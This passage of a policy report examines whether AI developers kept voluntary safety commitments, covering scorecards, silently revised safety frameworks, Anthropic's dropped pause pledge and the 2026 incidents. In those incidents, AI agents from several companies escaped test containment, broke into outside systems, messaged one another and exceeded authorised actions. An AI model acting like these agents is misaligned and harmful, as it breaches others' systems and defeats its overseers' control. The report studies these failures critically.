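| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives the average for model weights as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in one passage and full marks in a table. With either score, the average is the lowest of the eight.

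The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help members keep their commitments, which may have raised their scores. But its members also include the best-known AI developers, which had more staff to write documents and more reputation to lose, so the comparison can't show what membership contributed.

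Vague promises made some scores too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other scores may be too harsh, because a promise to guard model weights made little sense for several signatories that mostly don't develop their own models.

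The scorecard also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The search went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to make clear what they have done differently.

### What a zero means

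A zero means the researchers found no adequate public proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled most of the others privately, and information it shares with a government about a dangerous capability may well be confidential.

Companies can reasonably argue that they do more than they publish. Wang and colleagues compare their scorecard with the findings of Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, who in 2024 asked the first seven signatories what they had done and received six replies. She found evidence of testing, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and public reporting. Her findings largely match the scorecard, which makes it less likely that the low scores came only from a poor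 search, though the answers still came from the companies.

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a detailed account of how a company guards them could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats without revealing much that would help a thief. A company could show more sensitive details to a public body in confidence, as American nuclear operators do with some safety reports. The White House commitments included no mechanism, public or confidential, for monitoring what companies did.

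A score of zero is more serious when the company had promised to publish. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory safety evaluations for 11 of the 16 companies, although the commitments said that reports on new models should include them. These companies did not necessarily break their commitments, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text only those more powerful than the company's own best. The study scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and some of these models may not have met either test.

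The evidence is also nearly two years old, and most safety frameworks appeared after the researchers stopped collecting it.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Most of the largest developers kept their promise to publish a safety framework. Reputation should be able to enforce this kind of promise because it is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies, but listed six others that had promised one and not published it: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

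Stelling and colleagues at the risk management organisation SaferAI then asked what the twelve frameworks committed each company to do. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

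Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers gave less credit for wording such as "may consider" than for "will", and most companies used discretionary wording for major decisions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve companies had nothing on internal audit.

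The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and acknowledge that risk management is much younger in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision among its peers on every criterion. Companies could therefore make much firmer promises without inventing anything new. The room for improvement was greatest in governance, where copying peers would raise a typical score from 20% to 75%, and where steps such as naming an executive responsible for risk don't require advances in the science of testing models.

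The scores have other weaknesses. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included some of the same researchers. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model.

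The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades for nine companies, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts used this material to grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing each expert's marks. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in December 2025 did worse this time.

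These grades depend more on opinion than the other scores do. At least two panel members, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are outspoken critics of the industry, and readers can't check how an individual reviewer reached a grade. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

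| | White House indicators met, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for safety framework, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for information sharing, 2026 (same index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | B- |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | B- |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
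| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | D |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | D- |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all four measures, which suggests that they publish more than their competitors. The order below them is less certain. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta described specific ways its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind used wording that left it more discretion. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, also counted safety research and other documents, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

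### Transparency beyond safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures a wider range of disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used to train their models, and the models' use and effects after release. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House scorecard, which borrowed its method from the index, so the two projects are not fully independent.

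Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. Two of the four, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

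Even so, some companies scored far lower than they had in earlier editions of the index. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can meet almost all of the stricter indicators and still do business. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry.

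This is a serious weakness for the information flow condition, because the public learns facts about risk from the companies that wish to publish them, in whatever form those companies prefer.

### Changes that companies did not announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader could learn about changes to companies' promises from the companies' own announcements. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking for each old commitment in the new text and then for new commitments that had no predecessor.

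A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was (for example, replacing "must" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording a sentence without altering its force did not count.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement on its website. A change was announced if someone who read only this account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. If the account didn't identify the change at all, it was silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

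strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced three, partially announced five and did not announce 13. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, is 86% (18 of 21), and the lenient rate, which does not, is 62% (13 of 21). One partially announced change reduced how often Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft listed this as "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that the discussions could become less frequent.

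Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. Zhu excluded xAI's four revisions from these figures because xAI published no account of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, but later replaced this with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its own discretion. It did not include this among the twelve items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta's framework had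 applied to models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available. In early 2025, Meta removed the reference to matching them without changing the framework's version number.

Companies did announce some changes that made them look less cautious. Meta stated plainly in its list of changes that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In its account of its February 2026 revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. But in that same account, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic omitted or only partially announced two-thirds of the revision's 86 material changes. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

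Readers can therefore learn little about how complete an account is from its length. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, though with only eight revisions this pattern could be a coincidence. Marked-up copies that show every edit are more reliable, and Anthropic has published these for five revisions. Zhu traced one in full and found that Anthropic had marked all five material changes, whereas its written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them. Readers of a marked-up copy must still work out which edits matter and whether they weaken the promise.

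### Were the companies weakening their promises?

Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in a single revision. If these count as strengthening, slightly less than half of all material changes are weakenings. Neither figure is obviously the right measure. People who relied on a promise lose something when a company weakens it, even if the company adds others. But a framework can become stricter overall even as many of its clauses become looser.

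The difference between 70% and 52% also depends on how a reader counts partial announcements. By the lenient measure, companies were silent about nearly equal shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%). When they weakened a commitment, however, they were more likely to mention the subject without making clear what they had done, as Microsoft did with its discussions.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that people who write a list of changes record what they meant to change and may overlook the side effects. It draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which showed how specialisation can keep everyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. The second is that organisations show outsiders their reassuring features and say less about the rest. Zhu thinks the lower visibility of weakenings fits the second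 explanation better, but does not claim that anyone meant to conceal them. The lenient figures make the evidence for the second explanation modest.

Companies can reply that they revise their frameworks because they are learning. Tests that seemed useful in 2023 may have proved uninformative, and a company shouldn't be faulted for replacing a poor trigger with a better one. The Dutch privacy codes, which industries seldom revised, show the danger of leaving commitments unchanged. Anthropic, by contrast, published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Zhu's method measures only how far a commitment binds the company, so it counts dropping a useless test as a weakening.

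A company can reasonably change a promise because of what it has learned, but that doesn't justify leaving the change out of the announcement. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and explains them. Listing them would take little work, because the company already has both versions. New rules in the European Union and California require developers to explain revisions, but not to list every changed commitment.

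The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. The text of the promises supports this reading, but it doesn't show whether the companies' day-to-day precautions also became weaker.

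### How far to trust the silent revision rates

Zhu's figures depend on thousands of judgements about wording, and AI models made most of the initial ones. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, coded all 710 commitments under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Further runs of the same model produced different codes for some commitments, so Zhu re-examined 249, had new runs recode them without the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences.

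This process barely changed the strict rate, from 67% to 64%. But the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate is therefore much safer to quote.

As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced a change, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. However, the other models' strict rates in the sample were only three to six percentage points below Zhu's.

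Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently, and Zhu also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. The Claude models that coded them may share the same mistakes because they come from the same family. They were also judging revisions by their own developer, Anthropic, which account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates. Nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured Anthropic, but a second human reader would be a better check than another Claude model. Zhu has released the documents, rules and codes, so other researchers can do that check.

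The rates also depend on what counts as one change. If a company splits a promise into three sentences and weakens all of them, Zhu's method may count three silent changes where a casual reader would see one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu also doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, and banks or chemical companies might be just as quiet about changes to their voluntary codes.

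Despite these problems, many of the examples are easy to verify because Zhu quotes the old text, the new text and any announcement side by side. The claim that companies often change their promises without clearly telling readers rests on these quotations as well as on the percentages.

### What documents can't show about conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful internal practices but a thin framework may score lower than one with a detailed framework that its staff ignore. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results.

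Outsiders could spot that failure because xAI had promised to publish a document and it was missing. They can't check promises about internal conduct in the same way, since a company's website may look the same if it skips a test or overrules its safety staff. Studies of published documents can therefore show that a company failed to publish something, but not that it did the work it describes.

More disclosure of the same kind would not solve this. A researcher who scored Gujarat's plants on their old audit reports would have concluded that nearly all obeyed the limit for dust. The economists found otherwise by sending a second team to measure the smoke. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be raw test results, records of who opened the weight files, and minutes of the meeting where managers approved a release.

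## What happened when AI safety promises became costly

Events in 2026 showed outsiders more of what AI developers do, as opposed to what they publish. In February, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Between April and July, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, and in August Meta confirmed a similar case. OpenAI and Anthropic then suspended some of their research. If the economic models of promise-keeping are right, we should expect companies to honour promises that are easy to keep and to check, and to drop those that would slow them down against a competitor.

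### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted safeguards into numbered levels and tied each level to how dangerous a model's abilities were. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could build models faster than it could protect them. A 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Neither version made these commitments depend on what competitors did.

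The policy affected the company's behaviour while it lasted. To meet the third level, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on that level's safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says the cost was reasonable.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It announced the change and explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. This reasoning may be sound, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it takes effect, outsiders are left unsure how hard the original promise would have been to keep.

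Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the measures on the second list, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in some situations, mostly involving a "highly capable" model. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

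| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
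| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No commitment to delay |

A pause hurts a developer most when a careless competitor is close behind, so the promise to delay now mainly covers the cases in which delaying would hurt least. Han and colleagues' model of an AI race gives some support to conditional promises, since its most successful developers take precautions only if their rival has committed too. But those developers can see what the rival does and can penalise it for cheating, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make that judgement, although the board and a separate trust must also approve if the company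 relies heavily on the argument that others are creating the risk anyway.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its view, three developments since 2023 have made this worse. First, test results have been ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Second, governments have acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND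 describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has largely given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever its own arguments seem reasonable to it. The same critic gives the company credit for honesty, because openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. Other critics felt misled. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, although the company had always kept the right to revise it.

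Anthropic's argument about competitors is strong against an open-ended pause, but it had competitors in 2023 as well. By its own account, it had expected other companies and governments to follow its example by the time the strictest safeguards were needed, so the pledge depended on a hope that many readers had not noticed. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew the promise because it foresaw pressure to break it, which for anyone who had relied on the pledge is little different from breaking it under that pressure.

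Anthropic faced criticism but no other penalty, because nobody had the power to hold it to the earlier text. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the revision the most significant in the policy's history, and a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Anthropic replaced the pledge mostly with commitments to publish information. It will report on the risks of its models every three to six months, publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The economic models predict this pattern, but the evidence here is only one pledge by one company.

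### Releases without a safety report

Companies have also failed to keep promises that demanded much less of them, such as the 2023 White House promise to publish a safety report on each significant new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

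Both answers depended on the meaning of a word, and no public body had the authority to decide what that word meant. Google's answer is weaker, because a model that anyone can use carries the same risks whether or not its maker calls it experimental, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models available. OpenAI's answer better fits the wording of the commitments, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But if companies can decide for themselves which releases a promise covers, they can avoid keeping even an easy one when a deadline is close.

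### Break-ins during training and testing

The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or using websites. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists similar cases at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Those three companies traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them.

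Nearly all the written promises concerned a later stage, when a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. The company promises safeguards during development as well only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that the company never meant to release, and it ran with weaker safeguards than a public product. OpenAI may therefore have followed its framework fully and still lost control of its agents.

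The tests were part of what the companies had promised in 2023, when they agreed to check whether new models could help with cyber attacks. A realistic check requires a capable model, difficult targets and few restrictions on what the model may try. A promise to test for a danger is therefore incomplete unless it also includes containing the test, and the 2023 and 2024 commitments covered containment much less than testing.

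### Who learned of the incidents, and when

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| Google | May | September | Google confirmed it after a press report |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Late September | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister later announced it |
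| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI then announced its part |
| Meta | By August | August | Meta confirmed it after a press report |
| OpenAI and a German software wiki | Before September | 4 and 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed it |

Each delay combines the time a company takes to discover an incident with the time it then takes to disclose it. The first depends mostly on how well the company monitors its models, and the second on how candid it is. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and disclosed this promptly, a day later, but it could have discovered the problem sooner. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early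 July did not understand how serious this was. Similarly, the FAA's test pilots knew about a change to the 737 MAX that the agency's key engineers did not know about.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow both to discover the breach and to notify the government. Its agents accessed unpublished statistics in the national health insurance system on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August. It wrote to the government on 10 September, using a publicly listed email address. Discovery therefore took between six and eleven weeks, and notification another ten to forty days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays within the Australian government, so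 faster action by OpenAI would have removed only part of the delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that telling people early is better, even with partial information. The original reasoning had some basis, since a premature warning can name the wrong victim or cause needless alarm. But even a vague warning lets an agency search its own records and close the gap, which it cannot do if it hears nothing for twelve weeks. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

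The wiki incident damaged OpenAI's reputation for candour more than the other incidents did. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). In its defence, it cited the lack of a common standard for disclosure. None of the commitments made in 2023 and 2024 set a deadline for companies to tell an organisation that their model had entered its systems.

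According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' claim was about executives. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. Doing so could have answered much of the employees' account, which remains an allegation.

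On 16 September OpenAI published principles for disclosure, promising openness even before it has settled how serious an incident is. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* describes a case that such a promise can't fully solve. Agents had copied 53 images from ChatGPT users to public image-hosting sites. Before using the images for training, OpenAI had removed the details that linked them to users' accounts. This protected users' privacy but also left the company unable to warn them about the leak.

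### The pauses and the shelved model

The same companies also gave up research time and at least one product. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. On 18 August, OpenAI explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
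|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Until each type of work passed a security check |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside evaluations of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
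| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |

These measures cost money and took time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts estimated the computing cost of the Hugging Face investigation at $4 million to $15 million. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a wider search for incidents. These amounts are modest for a company of its size. A delayed model probably costs it more, but OpenAI has published no figure for that.

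During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) likewise describes a pause in only selected activities. That pause also had a drawback for safety, because it interrupted outside testing for cyber dangers, which Anthropic had promised in 2023. Suspending unsafe tests was reasonable, but outsiders learned less about the models while the suspension lasted.

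The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier press reports gave 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause around 25 September, so it took either about three weeks or only a few days to respond.

OpenAI had said that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, it had cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models and set teams of agents to try to escape, which uncovered new flaws that it fixed. These precautions are substantial, but OpenAI alone decided when they were good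 enough, and outside evaluators who had found other weaknesses in its systems said they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned release. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported the decision on 29 September, and Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named Astra as an example of how the company holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The document also says each model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

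### Why the companies held back

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, at which its framework required safeguards during development. It then restricted work on Astra to environments that met a stricter security standard and kept much of the rest paused, as that commitment implied. The framework therefore probably had some effect, at least on which work OpenAI stopped first.

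The promises explain the other pauses less well. OpenAI says its August pause followed from a commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Since OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, almost any decision would be consistent with that commitment. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, and none of the situations in which version 3.0 still required a delay clearly applied in the summer, but it paused some training anyway. Companies can evidently pause without a written promise that requires it, which weakens the case that promises caused the other pauses.

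Self-interest explains the earliest measures better than OpenAI's promises do. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Any business would disconnect machines that an intruder controlled, whatever it had promised. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could also be good business, because customers won't want an agent in their systems that exceeds its instructions.

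Runaway agents damage the AI company itself, so they are more like the plant accidents that Responsible Care seems to have reduced than the pollution it did not reduce. A developer's restraint with runaway agents is therefore little evidence of how it would behave if a profitable, obedient model made it easier for a stranger to build a biological weapon.

Public pressure can't explain why OpenAI first restricted its research clusters, because the company began immediately after finding the problem and within about a day of announcing its role. Pressure is a more plausible influence in September. By then the press had reported the wiki incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training just hours after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. Official investigations had also begun, so fear of legal consequences may have contributed, but the public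 evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of embarrassment.

A harder test would be whether a company pauses when the risk falls mostly on other people, no incident has become public and a competitor is about to overtake it. None of the pauses in 2026 met all three conditions, and they lasted only weeks, a delay that a leading company can probably make up. Still, they weaken the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, since OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice that summer and autumn without waiting for competitors to do the same.

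### Trust after the incidents

The Australian government objected largely to what OpenAI did after the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay in telling his government. OpenAI said that its agents had reached no personal health records, but it gave this assurance after keeping quiet for weeks. Kwon apologised in person and spoke of work to rebuild trust with Australians. OpenAI also promised immediate notice of future breaches and regular updates, which officials can check more easily than a general expression of regret.

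Public trust was low before any of this became known. In August, a month before the government revealed the Medicare breach, a JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while the rest were conflicted or unsure. This suggests that AI companies had little public goodwill when they asked to be trusted.

Companies have reasons to distrust governments as well. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, and the government responded by setting up a task force and reviewing whether the company had broken the law. Both steps were reasonable, but another developer might conclude that staying silent is safer. Smaller fines for self-reporting, like those the US Environmental Protection Agency offers, can ease this fear, but companies benefit from reporting only if they would otherwise face a real chance of being caught.

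Developers seldom have the evidence they need to trust each other. Anthropic's conditional promises apply only if it can tell how careful its competitors are, and it admits that it often can't. Public announcements of a pause help a little, but a competitor can't safely match a pause without knowing whether the other company is still waiting. Everyone outside OpenAI learned in October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier.

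### Why self-reported cases are a biased sample

OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, with more than 100 organisations notified by October. It has also carried out the most extensive search known from any company. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and activity going back to November 2025, and uses around 7,000 specialised processors. A company that kept few records and never looked could truthfully say that it knew of no incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how much this reassures depends on how thoroughly it searched.

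Companies also choose which discoveries to publish, and the wiki incident became public only because other people found it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found through its own check that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits and tried to break into a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. Incidents that crash a service or leave thousands of strange posts are much easier for outsiders to find than a quiet visit to a health statistics portal.

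The record of companies' restraint is biased in the same way. A company will usually announce that it has paused training, because the news makes it look responsible, but it has no reason to announce that its executives refused a pause its safety staff asked for. Counting known pauses therefore overstates how often companies choose caution, just as counting known incidents understates how often they lose control.

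Independent searches would allow a rough correction to a company's count. Suppose the company lists 100 affected organisations, and outside investigators who have not seen the list find 20. If 15 of those 20 are on the list, the company has probably found about three-quarters of the cases, so the true total is around 133. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The result is likely to be too low, because both searches tend to find conspicuous incidents and miss hidden ones. Even this estimate requires an outsider with the technical skill to conduct a separate search and access to the company's list afterwards.

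## The expertise of public agencies and the independence of outside evaluators

An outsider would need technical skill and access to OpenAI's records to check the company's count of incidents. Public agencies and private evaluators each have some of both. Several governments now employ people who can test an advanced AI model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside researchers work inside the companies.

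### Three public agencies

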